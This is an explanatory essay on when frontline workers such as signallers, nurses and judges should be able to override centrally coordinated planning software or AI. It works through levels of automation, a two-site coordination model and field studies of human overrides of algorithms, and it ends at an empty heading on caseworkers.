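# When Frontline Staff Should Be Able to Override Centrally Coordinated AI

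## What is a frontline override, and how do people lose it?

A frontline override occurs when someone who works close to an operation departs from a centrally computed plan. Railways, power grids, financial markets and hospitals all use systems that compute one plan for many places at once, and in each, a person on the spot can usually still change what happens. How much of that freedom to keep is an old question in control rooms, and it matters more as software does more of the planning.

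Suppose a stopping train is standing at a platform at about five on a weekday afternoon, with its doors shut and the line ahead clear. The control centre tells the signaller, the railway worker who sets signals and points, to hold it for four minutes. The reason lies well outside the signaller's area and doesn't show on their screen. An express is running late, and if the stopping train leaves now, it will reach a junction first and keep the express behind it for the next thirty miles. But station staff have just phoned the signaller to say that the platform is filling up and people are standing close to the edge, which the control centre doesn't know.

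The scene is imaginary, but both parts of it are common. According to Rail Engineer, even the large signal boxes of the last century covered a limited area and gave a restricted view of the order in which trains were approaching. Central planning provides a wider view. Goverde's keynote on railway traffic management describes a "real-time traffic plan" that sets the exact route of every train, its target times and the order of trains at switches and crossings. In this scheme, software revises the plan as it forecasts conflicts, and signallers, drivers and automatic systems all work from the same version.

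### The coordinator, the worker and four kinds of override

The central coordinator is the system, automatic or partly human, that computes one plan for many sites. A frontline worker is the person nearest the operation who can still change what happens, such as a signaller, a control room engineer on a power grid, a trader, or a charge nurse, who runs a hospital ward for one shift. An override is any action by that worker that departs from the coordinator's plan.

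Many coordinators in service are conventional software that follows rules written by programmers, not AI systems that learn from data. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), railway traffic management still relies heavily on mathematical optimisation, with machine learning entering through projects such as Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant. Rule-based software is sometimes called AI too. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* calls Automatic Route Setting, a British signalling program from the 1980s that follows fixed rules, an early form of artificial intelligence.

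Overrides differ in how much of the plan the worker replaces. A stop halts an activity without replacing it. In a refusal, the worker declines one instruction, usually because it looks unsafe or impossible. A substitution replaces the planned action with one the worker prefers. In a takeover, staff run the operation locally because the coordinator is unavailable or they no longer trust it.

| | Rail | Markets | Power grids | Hospitals |
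|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A signaller sets signals to danger after a report of a person on the track | A trader switches off a program that is flooding the market with orders | An engineer halts a switching sequence because a repair crew is still on the line | A charge nurse halts admissions to a ward after a suspected infection |
| Refusal | A signaller declines to route a long train into a short platform | A trader declines to release an order with an absurd price | An engineer declines to disconnect a line while its neighbour is out of service | A nurse declines to give a treatment that would harm this patient |
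| Substitution | A signaller sends the local train ahead of the express | A trader sells in smaller lots than the program chose | An engineer cuts output at a different power station from the one in the plan | A charge nurse gives the free bed to a different patient |
| Takeover | Signallers set every route by hand after the planning system fails | Dealers trade by telephone during an outage | A regional control room runs its own area after losing contact with the centre | Staff assign beds from a whiteboard |

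Refusal is hard to distinguish from substitution when the only alternative to an instruction is its opposite. A signaller who refuses to hold the train has in effect sent it, and has changed the order of trains at a junction many miles away. If the signaller instead rings the control centre, reports the crowded platform and lets the coordinator compute a new plan for the whole line, that is replanning rather than an override.

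### From advice to action without a local say

Engineers usually describe the division of work between people and machines as a scale of levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents, traces such scales to a ten-level list that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, prints a version of it. At the lowest level, the system offers no help. As the levels rise, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. Above that, it acts only if the user approves, then acts unless the user vetoes within a limited time. At the next levels, it acts first and informs the user later, then only on request, then only if it finds this necessary. At the highest level, it acts with no human intervention.

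The important change for overrides is the one from approval to veto, because it reverses the effect of a worker's silence. Under approval, which is a form of advisory mode, nothing happens until somebody accepts the plan, so a worker who is busy with something else blocks it. Under a veto, that worker's silence counts as consent and the plan goes ahead.

GridOptions, an AI tool in a transmission grid operator's control room, works in advisory mode. It forecasts overloaded lines up to a day ahead and offers engineers several plans for relieving them, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the engineers keep full control of what happens next, and more advanced modes should wait until the tool has proved reliable and understandable.

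Automatic Route Setting is near the veto step. The program sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. Signallers can switch it off, disable it over one stretch of track, or set a route themselves before it does. But *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) explains that the program does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate it from experience. This makes their veto less useful than it would be if they could see the route in advance.

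Adding a planner above automatic route setting (ARS) moves the decision further from the signaller. On the Great Western main line out of London, a conventional program called Luminate replans services and passes the changes to ARS, which carries them out. Modern Railways' *Traffic Management does the clever stuff* quotes a speaker at a demonstration saying that the planner "can throw the new plan at the ARS". A coordinator can also have more authority in one area than in another. Railway Gazette described plans for the Thameslink route in which the traffic management system would feed route setting directly in the central London core but send only advisory messages to signallers up to about 20 minutes' travel away.

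As AI agents become more autonomous, people lose different kinds of override at different stages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. A "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any time. A "consultant" may have no means of taking control or freely editing the output, but can pause the agent and ask for changes. An "approver" gives or withholds consent in specified risky situations, and an "observer" can only watch or switch the agent off. Users therefore lose takeover and substitution early, keep refusal for longer, and keep the ability to stop the agent longest. The paper's examples are agents doing research on a computer for one user, which is very different from running a rail network, but the order seems plausible there too. The paper also treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so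 even a very capable planning system can be made to wait for permission.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the ladder because it places human control and automation on a single line, implying that more of one must mean less of the other. He argues that good designs can offer a lot of both. Sheridan, too, later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. The ladder also describes only what a design permits, which a worker may be unable to do in practice.

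### Formal and practical authority

Formal authority is what the rules allow a worker to do, while practical authority is what the worker can do given the limits of time, screens, workload, discipline and skill. The distinction comes from the economics of organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which is called real authority.

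Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose a project. With probability *E* the boss finds out what each project is worth, and then picks the best one. If the boss learns nothing, the subordinate still finds out with probability *e* and proposes a favourite. The boss's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value of the boss's best project, *α* is the fraction of that value the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of finding out. As long as *α* is above zero, a boss who has learned nothing does better by approving the proposal than by guessing. The boss keeps the right to say no, and the subordinate makes the decision.

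In the frontline case, the worker is the boss and the coordinator makes the proposals. The coordinator nearly always has a proposal, so *e* is close to 1. If even a diligent worker has time to check only one proposal in twenty, *E* is 0.05 and the coordinator's choice stands in about 95% of cases, although a human has approved every one. The formula also implies that an extra unit of checking is worth *B*(1 − *eα*), which shrinks towards zero as the proposals improve, so a better coordinator gives the worker less reason to check. The model fits this case imperfectly because Aghion and Tirole wrote about people with careers and private interests, and software has neither. Their boss also answers to nobody, while a nurse or a signaller has a manager.

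*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a person needs to intervene in an AI system. Besides permission, they need the skill to carry out the intervention, the willingness to take the risk and a correct understanding of the situation, and the intervention must not take too much time, effort or money. Someone who has permission may still be unable to intervene if any of these other conditions isn't met.

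Railway signalling gives the clearest example of how a lack of time and information can weaken an override. Balfe and colleagues observed 21 experienced signallers working with Automatic Route Setting, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes. Interventions took up 9% of the time on average, and a typical one, made with a trackerball, lasted 8 seconds. The average telephone call lasted 28 seconds. If those figures hold when trains are late, phoning someone to ask the reason for a plan takes over three times as long as changing it. A signaller under pressure is then likely either to accept the plan or to change it without knowing its purpose.

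Staff who rarely override a system may still have the power to do so. In the same study, the signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how the program worked and why it made its decisions. They may have had less reason to step in. The sample was small and most sessions ran smoothly, so we can learn little from Balfe and colleagues about what happens when things go wrong, which is when practical authority matters most.

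Discipline can take away an override even when the worker has the time and knowledge to use it. The clearest case involves an insurer's prediction tool, although that tool doesn't coordinate a network. naviHealth, a company in the UnitedHealth group, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. According to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database, which cites documents obtained by the news site Stat, case managers were told in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the prediction. The company narrowed the target to 1% in 2023, and managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and that the company did not use them to decide coverage. Testimony to the US Senate's health committee (HELP) describes a patient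 whose doctors and therapists recommended 30 days of daily therapy, while the algorithm predicted 14.2 to 17.8 days. The denial came on day 16 and coverage ended two days later, even though, by the companies' account, human reviewers make every final decision. One patient's story cannot show that reviewers never departed from the prediction, but the reported targets show how a company could punish departures while describing the number as a guide.

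A performance score can have a similar effect without an explicit order. A nurse on Kaiser Permanente's telephone service told The Markup (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care*, 2026) about a call from an elderly woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis. The nurse wanted to stay on the line and comfort her, but held back for fear of a lower monthly score and a reprimand for "going off script". In this case, the technology measured the nurse's work but did not plan it.

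Some workers lack even the formal right to override. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, in which 24% said AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union has a stake in the result because it campaigns for a right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge". That protection matters because workers who can lose their jobs for overriding AI have little more than formal authority.

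Of the conditions for an override, skill is the easiest for managers to overlook, because it fades with disuse. The FAA standard requires that people be able to resume manual control when an automated system fails, without depending on manual skills that the automation may have eroded. In other cases, staff were never taught the skill. Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight control function (conventional software) out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

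### Whether the override is worth keeping

None of this proves that frontline staff should have more practical authority. One view is that local changes mostly damage a better plan. The coordinator has data from the whole network and the worker has only a fraction of it, so a change that helps one site can have a spillover, an effect on places the worker can't see and isn't responsible for. Managers add that people make mistakes. When Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, and its suppliers introduced automatic route setting at Three Bridges, south of London, Network Rail's capital delivery director told Railway Gazette that it would improve train performance and reduce signallers' workload and possible errors. This was the buyer's forecast at launch. But some people who favour human control also accept the general point. Gaube and her co-authors acknowledge that human oversight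 can introduce errors and biases, and Shneiderman considers excessive human control a danger alongside excessive automation, citing systems that stop train drivers from taking curves too fast.

The opposing view starts from local knowledge, meaning facts that people at the site know but that are missing from the coordinator's data. American Nurse gives the example of an alert that marks a recovering patient as high-risk because of slight changes in her vital signs. Her nurse knows that her heart rate always runs a little high and that she is anxious about going home, and can see that her colour and breathing have improved. The AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page includes a real episode from February 2026, in which a nurse in Nevada reportedly described an AI sepsis alert that prompted intravenous fluids for a dialysis patient, which could have been harmful, and clinicians stepped in. Staff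 also can't assume that a widely used tool is a good one. Scientific American reports that later evaluations found a sepsis model from the software company Epic much less accurate than its marketing suggested, though Epic says that the model improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a newer version performs better.

These two views are partly about different situations. The hospital examples do not address the worry about spillovers, because a nurse who ignores an alert about one patient changes little for anyone else. The case for the central plan is strongest when the relevant facts are already in the data, and a crowded platform may not be. In a particular case, the sides disagree about whether the information the worker lacks matters more than the information the coordinator lacks, and that depends a good deal on what the worker proposes to do. A signaller can refuse to bring another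 train into a packed station knowing only that it is packed. To send the held train early, the signaller has to guess what will happen at a junction out of sight. A takeover during an outage differs from both, because the coordinator may have no current plan to compare it with.

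## Why can a sensible local change make the whole network worse?

Spillovers occur because sites share resources. Two trains need the same junction, two wards draw on the same pool of beds, and a hospital that diverts ambulances relieves its own emergency department by sending patients to its neighbours. A central plan usually accounts for this sharing, so each site's instructions make sense only if the other sites follow theirs.

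A model with two sites is enough to work out when a local change does more harm than good. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) uses this model to study companies with two divisions, each run by a human manager. The paper isn't about AI, but the arithmetic is the same whether a person or a program computes the plan.

### Two sites and one missing fact

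The joint loss of the two sites is

(*d*₁ − θ₁)² + (*d*₂ − θ₂)² + 2δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the actions taken at site 1 and site 2, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the actions that would suit local conditions there. The terms containing θ measure how badly each action fits its own site. The remaining term is the cost of being out of step, and δ sets how much that matters. It carries a 2 because each site bears a cost of δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)². Squaring makes one large mismatch cost more than several small ones.

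Suppose that, according to the coordinator's data, θ₁ and θ₂ are both 0. Its best plan is then 0 for both sites, with an expected loss of zero. But the worker at site 1 can see that θ₁ is actually 2. θ₂ is 0, as expected, and δ is 1.

If the worker obeys, both sites take the same action, but site 1's action is wrong by 2, so the loss is 2² = 4. If the worker switches fully to 2, the action is right for site 1 but differs from site 2's by 2, so the loss is 2 × 1 × 2² = 8. The override doubles the loss even though the worker was right about the local facts.

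A smaller change does better. With site 2 fixed at 0, the joint loss is (*d*₁ − 2)² + 2*d*₁². Its slope, 2(*d*₁ − 2) + 4*d*₁, is zero when *d*₁ = 2/3, where the loss is 16/9 + 8/9, or about 2.67.

The worker can also report the fact and let the coordinator replan both sites. Setting both slopes to zero gives *d*₁ + *d*₂ = 2 and (1 + 4δ)(*d*₁ − *d*₂) = 2. With δ = 1 the gap between the sites is 0.4, so the new plan is 1.2 for site 1 and 0.8 for site 2. The loss is 0.8² + 0.8² + 2 × 0.4² = 1.6.

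| With δ = 1 | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Loss at site 1 | Loss at site 2 | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Switch fully | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Measured change | 2/3 | 0 | 2.22 | 0.44 | 2.67 |
| Report and replan | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The spillover is the change in site 2's loss, which rises from 0 to 4 after a full switch. A worker whose screen shows only how well the action fits site 1 would see a loss fall from 4 to 0 and might reasonably think the override had worked.

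The full switch produces a loss of 8δ and obedience a loss of 4, so the switch is better only when δ is below 1/2. The size of the local problem doesn't affect this threshold, because θ₁² multiplies both losses. A worker who finds conditions far from what the plan assumed therefore has more reason to act, but no more reason to ignore the rest of the network.

The best change that site 1 can make alone results in a loss of 8δ/(1 + 2δ), which is always less than the loss of 4 from obeying. Replanning reduces the loss to 8δ/(1 + 4δ). The difference between the two is large when staying in step matters a great deal. At δ = 10, site 1's change saves about 5% of the loss from obeying, while replanning saves just over half.

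### What the worker needs to know

The best measured change is (θ₁ + 2δ*d*₂)/(1 + 2δ). To calculate it, the worker needs to know the local conditions, the action planned at the other site and the harm done by being out of step, but not the conditions at the other site. A control room screen can leave out even the planned action, as with Automatic Route Setting.

The worker may need only rough knowledge. A change in the right direction beats obeying if it is less than twice the best change, so with δ = 1 the worker can change by up to 4/3 without doing harm. Caution also limits the loss from a mistake. If θ₁ was 0 and the worker misread it as 2, a full switch adds a loss of 12, the measured change adds 1.33, and obeying adds none. Since the measured change reduces the loss by the same 1.33 when the worker is right, it helps on average if such readings are right more than half the time.

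Even a selfish worker can improve on the plan if they feel some of the loss from poor coordination. Someone who cares only about site 1's losses, including its share of that loss, would choose 1, and the joint loss would be 3. Someone who feels none of it would make the full switch. This could easily happen when a worker's decision causes delays thirty miles away, in an area another team is responsible for.

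### Holding one train

Suppose a dispatcher is about to send off a train when a connecting service arrives late at the next platform. Its passengers need two minutes to cross, but the coordinator has no information about them. It has timed the dispatcher's train to fit with another at a junction they both use. That other train is now at a different station. Let *d* be the number of minutes each train leaves late, while δ stays at 1.

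Leaving on time strands the passengers. Holding the train for the full two minutes saves them, but it throws the two trains out of step and does twice as much harm as leaving on time. If the dispatcher has to act alone, the best choice is to hold the train for 40 seconds. If there is time to report the late connection, the coordinator holds this train for 72 seconds and the other for 48.

Replanning depends on the second dispatcher's cooperation. Under the new plan, the second dispatcher's train waits to help passengers its dispatcher can't see, and site 2's loss rises from 0 to 0.8. If that dispatcher sends the train on time anyway while the first train is held for 72 seconds, the joint loss is 3.52, which is worse than a 40-second hold with no replanning.

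The 40-second hold also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that part of a remedy brings part of the benefit. Passengers who need two minutes may gain nothing from 40 seconds, and the order of two trains at a junction can't be partly changed. If each train can leave only on time or two minutes late, the dispatcher acting alone must choose between losses of 4 and 8. Even the coordinator can't get below 4, since delaying both trains moves the misfit to site 2. For choices like these, the case for obeying is stronger than the version with delays of any length suggests.

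### No time to replan, or two overrides at once

If the worker obeys the old plan while waiting for a new one, replanning beats a lasting measured change only if the new plan arrives within the first four-ninths of the period. If the action can be adjusted later, the worker can do better than either by making the measured change at once, reporting the fact, and following the new plan when it arrives. This works for a power station's output but not for a train that has already left.

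The coordinator's view of the network also goes out of date while it is being assembled. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, work out when a fresh local reading is more useful than an older view of the whole network. They measure age against the coherence time *T*, the time scale on which an old reading stops predicting the present. In their simplest example, the task is to estimate the current average of two independent signals. A fresh reading of one signal gives a better estimate than old readings of both once the old readings are more than about 0.35*T* old. By the same ratio, if crowding on platforms had a coherence time of ten minutes, a network-wide count more than about three and a half minutes old would be less useful than a current look at one platform.

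When sites are more strongly linked, it is worth waiting longer for the wider view. In a model of many sites drawing on one shared resource, the longest worthwhile wait is ½ log(1 + γ/*q*) coherence times, where γ is the cost of straining the resource and *q* is the cost of adjusting locally. This wait is 0.35 coherence times when γ equals *q* and 1.15 when γ is nine times *q*. In the platform example, 1.15 coherence times is about eleven and a half minutes.

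The most useful view may also cover more than one site but less than the whole network. In a simulated ring of 64 sites, Moeller and Krishnamachari changed only how far away conditions still mattered to the decision, and the best distance to look rose from one neighbour in each direction to five. A regional control room could therefore be better placed than either the platform or the national centre. However, their results compare one kind of information with the other, and a dispatcher who can see both the platform and an old plan has more information than either gives alone. They also assume that everyone shares a goal and that today's actions don't affect tomorrow's conditions. The second assumption is plainly untrue when a train is held at a platform.

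If both sites override at once, the outcome depends on whether the facts they have seen call for the same change. Suppose θ is 2 at both sites, perhaps because the same storm has hit them. Obeying gives a loss of 8, while two full switches give no loss because the sites are still in step. But if θ is 2 at one site and −2 at the other, two full switches give a loss of 32, compared with 8 for obeying and 6.4 for replanning. Two measured changes, each made on the assumption that the other site will stick to the plan, give a loss of 7.1. When the facts at the two sites are unrelated and both cases are equally likely, the average loss is 16 for full switches and 5.3 for measured changes. Large overrides are therefore much riskier when others may be overriding too, which is one argument for override budgets that limit how many departures staff can make.

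### When managers exaggerate

So far the worker has reported honestly. Alonso and colleagues studied managers who don't, because each cares more about their own division than about the other. A number λ measures this bias. At λ = 1/2, a manager cares equally about both divisions, and at λ = 1 only about their own. Headquarters wants the highest total profit but can't observe local conditions, so it has to rely on the managers' reports.

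In the same example, with θ₁ = 2 and δ = 1, an honest report from site 1's manager leads to the plan of 1.2 and 0.8, and each site loses 0.8. A manager who cares only about site 1 would gain by convincing headquarters that θ₁ was 3. The plan would then be 1.8 and 1.2. Site 1's loss would fall to 0.4, but site 2's would rise to 1.8, and the total would rise from 1.6 to 2.2.

Headquarters knows that managers have this incentive and discounts what they say. Managers face no direct penalty for what they report, and nobody can check it, a situation that economists call cheap talk. In equilibrium, a manager can credibly convey only a range in which θ lies, and the ranges widen as conditions become more extreme. Headquarters therefore gets the least precise information about the most unusual conditions, when local knowledge would be most useful.

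Leaving decisions to managers can be better even when coordination matters a great deal. As the importance of coordination (δ) increases, headquarters imposes more of a compromise, and managers exaggerate more to resist it. If the managers instead talk to each other and make their own decisions, a higher δ improves communication, because both stand to lose from a mismatch and each has more reason to listen. When managers care only about their own divisions and δ = 1, about 10% of the variation in local conditions fails to reach headquarters, and 18% fails to reach the other manager. As δ grows without limit, both figures approach 14%.

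Decentralisation also has the advantage that each manager knows their own conditions exactly. If managers are only slightly biased, their decisions are close to the best ones, and small departures from the best decision do little harm. Alonso and colleagues prove that when λ is above 1/2 but below 17/28 (about 0.61), decentralisation performs better than centralisation however large δ is. It also performs better at any level of bias if δ is small enough. Centralisation performs better when bias and the need for coordination are both large.

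Decentralisation can do better when coordination matters greatly, but in these examples its advantage is very small, and it loses by more when managers are strongly biased. On a scale where ignoring local conditions gives a loss of 1, perfect information with δ = 1 reduces the loss to 0.40. The paper's formulas give a loss of 0.420 under decentralisation and 0.421 under centralisation when λ is 0.6. With fully self-interested managers, the loss is 0.50 under decentralisation and 0.46 under centralisation.

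The case for local control is also weaker for frontline overrides than in the main version of the model, where both managers talk first and then act simultaneously. A dispatcher who holds a train acts first and leaves others to adjust. In Alonso and colleagues' analysis of this case, the manager who moves first adapts more closely to local conditions, knowing that the other will have to follow. With any bias at all, centralisation performs better once coordination is important enough. For a given importance of coordination (δ), however, decentralisation still performs better if the bias is small enough.

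Employers have some control over that bias. Before 1918, division managers at General Motors had contracts that gave them a share of their own division's profits, whatever the company earned. The company later introduced a bonus plan that rewarded contributions to both the division and the company, and its long-time president Alfred Sloan considered this almost as important as its coordinating committees in making decentralisation work. A railway that judges signallers only on delays in their own area moves λ towards 1 and should expect worse overrides.

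Laboratory experiments, all with people rather than AI coordinators, support only parts of this theory. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, had 238 students in Mexico City play a version of the model. Misleading or unclear communication accounted for only 6% of the avoidable losses, and the other 94% came from how players used what they had learned. When local fit mattered more than coordination, players who made their own decisions should in theory have given their own conditions a weight of 0.75, but they gave them 0.49. This is the opposite of the usual worry about overrides, which is that local staff will give their own conditions too much weight. Central decision-makers did give each site's conditions too much weight, 0.95 when 0.71 was best. On average, both distortions disappeared when everyone could see the conditions at both sites. The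 students were playing for small sums and had no passengers in front of them, so frontline staff may behave differently.

How people communicate also seems to matter. Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, tested a related game in which the people with the information had good reason to lie about it. Central control worked best when everyone could chat freely, because lying almost vanished and groups achieved about half the possible gains from using local information. With preset messages, lying was common and the gains disappeared. They conclude that existing theories may underestimate the benefits of centralisation. By contrast, in *Centralization vs. Decentralization*, an experiment on who should govern a financial network, communication helped shared authority more than it helped a single decision-maker. The games differ too much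 to settle the matter, but the chat result is a reason to let staff explain a problem by telephone instead of choosing a code from a menu.

### When the centre reads sensors

Sensors remove the strategic part of the argument, because a camera that counts people on a platform has no incentive to inflate its count. If sensors gave the coordinator an accurate and current value for every θ, it could always choose the best joint plan, and no division of authority could do better. The 2008 paper's case for decentralisation would then no longer apply, because it depends on headquarters being poorly informed.

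Software also weakens the model's assumption that headquarters can't commit in advance to how it will respond to a report. Exaggeration is worth trying in the model because of this assumption. Alonso and colleagues note that in theories where organisations can make such commitments, central control is always at least as good as decentralisation. A coordinator that applies a fixed, published rule comes closer to making such a commitment than a human manager does, at least until somebody changes the rule.

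But some data that look like sensor readings are really reports from staff. A hospital's bed system may show a bed as free only after a nurse types it in, and a short-staffed ward has a reason to enter it late. Staff then have an incentive to distort the facts again, and the coordinator may find the distortion harder to discount because the entry looks like a measurement.

Sensors can also miss the relevant fact altogether, as in the two-site example, where nobody lied but the coordinator still had θ₁ wrong. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect such gaps to shrink. They argue that advanced AI will favour central control by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can use and letting one decision-maker process much more of it. Their early example is a 1980s expert system that Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used to tell each shop when to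 mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They accept that people on the spot may keep an advantage in reading physical and social cues and in rare situations with little past data, and that communication delays can favour local decisions even when machines make all of them. Control rooms have to deal with all of these conditions. A camera may well detect the crowded platform, but it is harder to install a sensor for an event nobody expected.

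AI could also improve the override itself. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that a lot of hard-to-share knowledge is at headquarters, and that AI could carry it to local staff. He has businesses such as restaurants in mind, but the idea fits the two-site model well. The worker at site 1 knows θ₁ but not *d*₂ or δ, which the coordinator could display next to each instruction. That would help the worker choose 2/3 instead of 2 and cut the loss from 8 to 2.67. Reducing it to 1.6 would still require a change at site 2, which the worker at site 1 cannot make.

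## Do people improve on algorithms when they override them?

In the two-site model, the worker at site 1 is right about local conditions, and an override can harm only site 2. Real workers can also be wrong about their own site. Researchers have studied how often this happens in courts, shops and public agencies, usually by comparing what people chose with what an algorithm would have done alone. Most of these algorithms are statistical scorecards or optimisation programs, much simpler than current AI systems.

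### Bail judges and a risk score

The most detailed evidence comes from the bail courts of a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. A scorecard gave each defendant points for factors such as past convictions and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Their only legal aim was to release most people while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low.

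On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

These figures are hard to obtain because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody can see whether detaining that person was a mistake. Judges also differ in strictness, and one who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, whatever their skill. Angelova and her co-authors therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

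Δ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ

Here *M*ⱼ is the share of judge *j*'s released defendants who committed misconduct. *M*ₛ is the share who would have done so if the city had released the same proportion of people, starting with the lowest risk scores. If Δ is above zero, the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

The difficulty is in estimating *M*ₛ, because the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. The court's shift system solves this problem by assigning judges to cases almost at random, so the low-scoring defendants who come before one judge resemble those who come before another. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of them commit misconduct. The researchers take the 80% of all defendants with the lowest scores and look at how other judges treated them. If judges who release 90% of this group see 14% misconduct, and judges who release 95% see 15%,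 a straight line through those points reaches 16% at full release. The first judge's overrides have then cost two percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

The conclusion depends on extending that line correctly. Several ways of extending it gave similar results, but assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant would put the share of underperforming judges between 0% and 98%. The estimates are also too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably, and 10% of the 62 judges is only about six people. For this reason, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the findings about the better judges as suggestive.

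The better and worse judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants who were similar on the factors it used, so a court that only counted overrides would learn little about which judges made good ones.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the scorecard ignored. Most decided before the hearing, using a written report that also described the charges in detail and sometimes noted signs of mental illness or a threat to a victim. The researchers built a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions from the scorecard's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed their predicted decisions, so the extra information probably helped them. The worse judges did less well than their predicted decisions,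 which suggests that the same kind of information added noise.

Some of that noise came from judges reacting to other defendants' cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) found that the worse judges released fewer people after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few work periods, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Much of the better judges' local knowledge was already written down, so a better algorithm could probably use some of it.

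### Car parts and fashion prices

Retailers can test this more directly by following their staff's overrides in some places and ignoring them in others. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's (2020) *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, an American car parts retailer did this for 12 months with more than 30,000 products. Its software used vehicle registrations, weather and sales histories to flag slow-selling parts for removal. The company's buyers overrode more than half of these choices and kept the parts on the shelves. Following these overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

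According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the buyers' overrides raised profit on new parts by more than 23%, but the buyers lost money on older parts, which made up most of the range. A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from, but the buyers could ask the manufacturers, who also supply the car dealers that do warranty repairs and so see early which parts are failing.

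In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, merchants adjusted the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which then worked out the stock levels itself, much as in replanning. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that profit was 4.92% higher than with automation alone. The contrast with the earlier experiment is encouraging for replanning, but the two involved different decisions, so they don't prove that correcting inputs is better than correcting outputs.

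The gains were again very uneven. In the second experiment, the merchants' changes cut the mean squared forecast error by about 60% on new products, which made up only 3% of the 17,476 products, but made almost no difference on established ones. The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about 97% of the net gain in profit, while on some low-margin products the changes reduced profit.

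At the online fashion retailer Zalando, a program forecasts demand for each product in each country and sets discounts to maximise profit, subject to a revenue target. Category managers, who follow trends in areas such as men's outdoor clothing, can discount a product further. They know about shifts in taste that don't yet show in the sales data, but they apply the same discount in every country, so they pay less attention to local conditions than the program does.

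*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked these discounts at random without telling the managers. Three of the four authors worked for Zalando. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the half of human discounts that the company's forecasts ranked lowest. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit on these items was probably already close to zero.

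The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every human discount for 13 days. On the products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no clear change overall. However, blocking the better-ranked half of the discounts reduced profit. The ranking used only the difference between the profit margins forecast at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price, so the company could predict fairly well which overrides would increase profit. Whether an override succeeds also depends on its goal. Blocking the discounts reduced revenue, and a manager who wanted to clear stock might consider a discount successful even if it earned no extra profit.

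### Caseworkers and their managers

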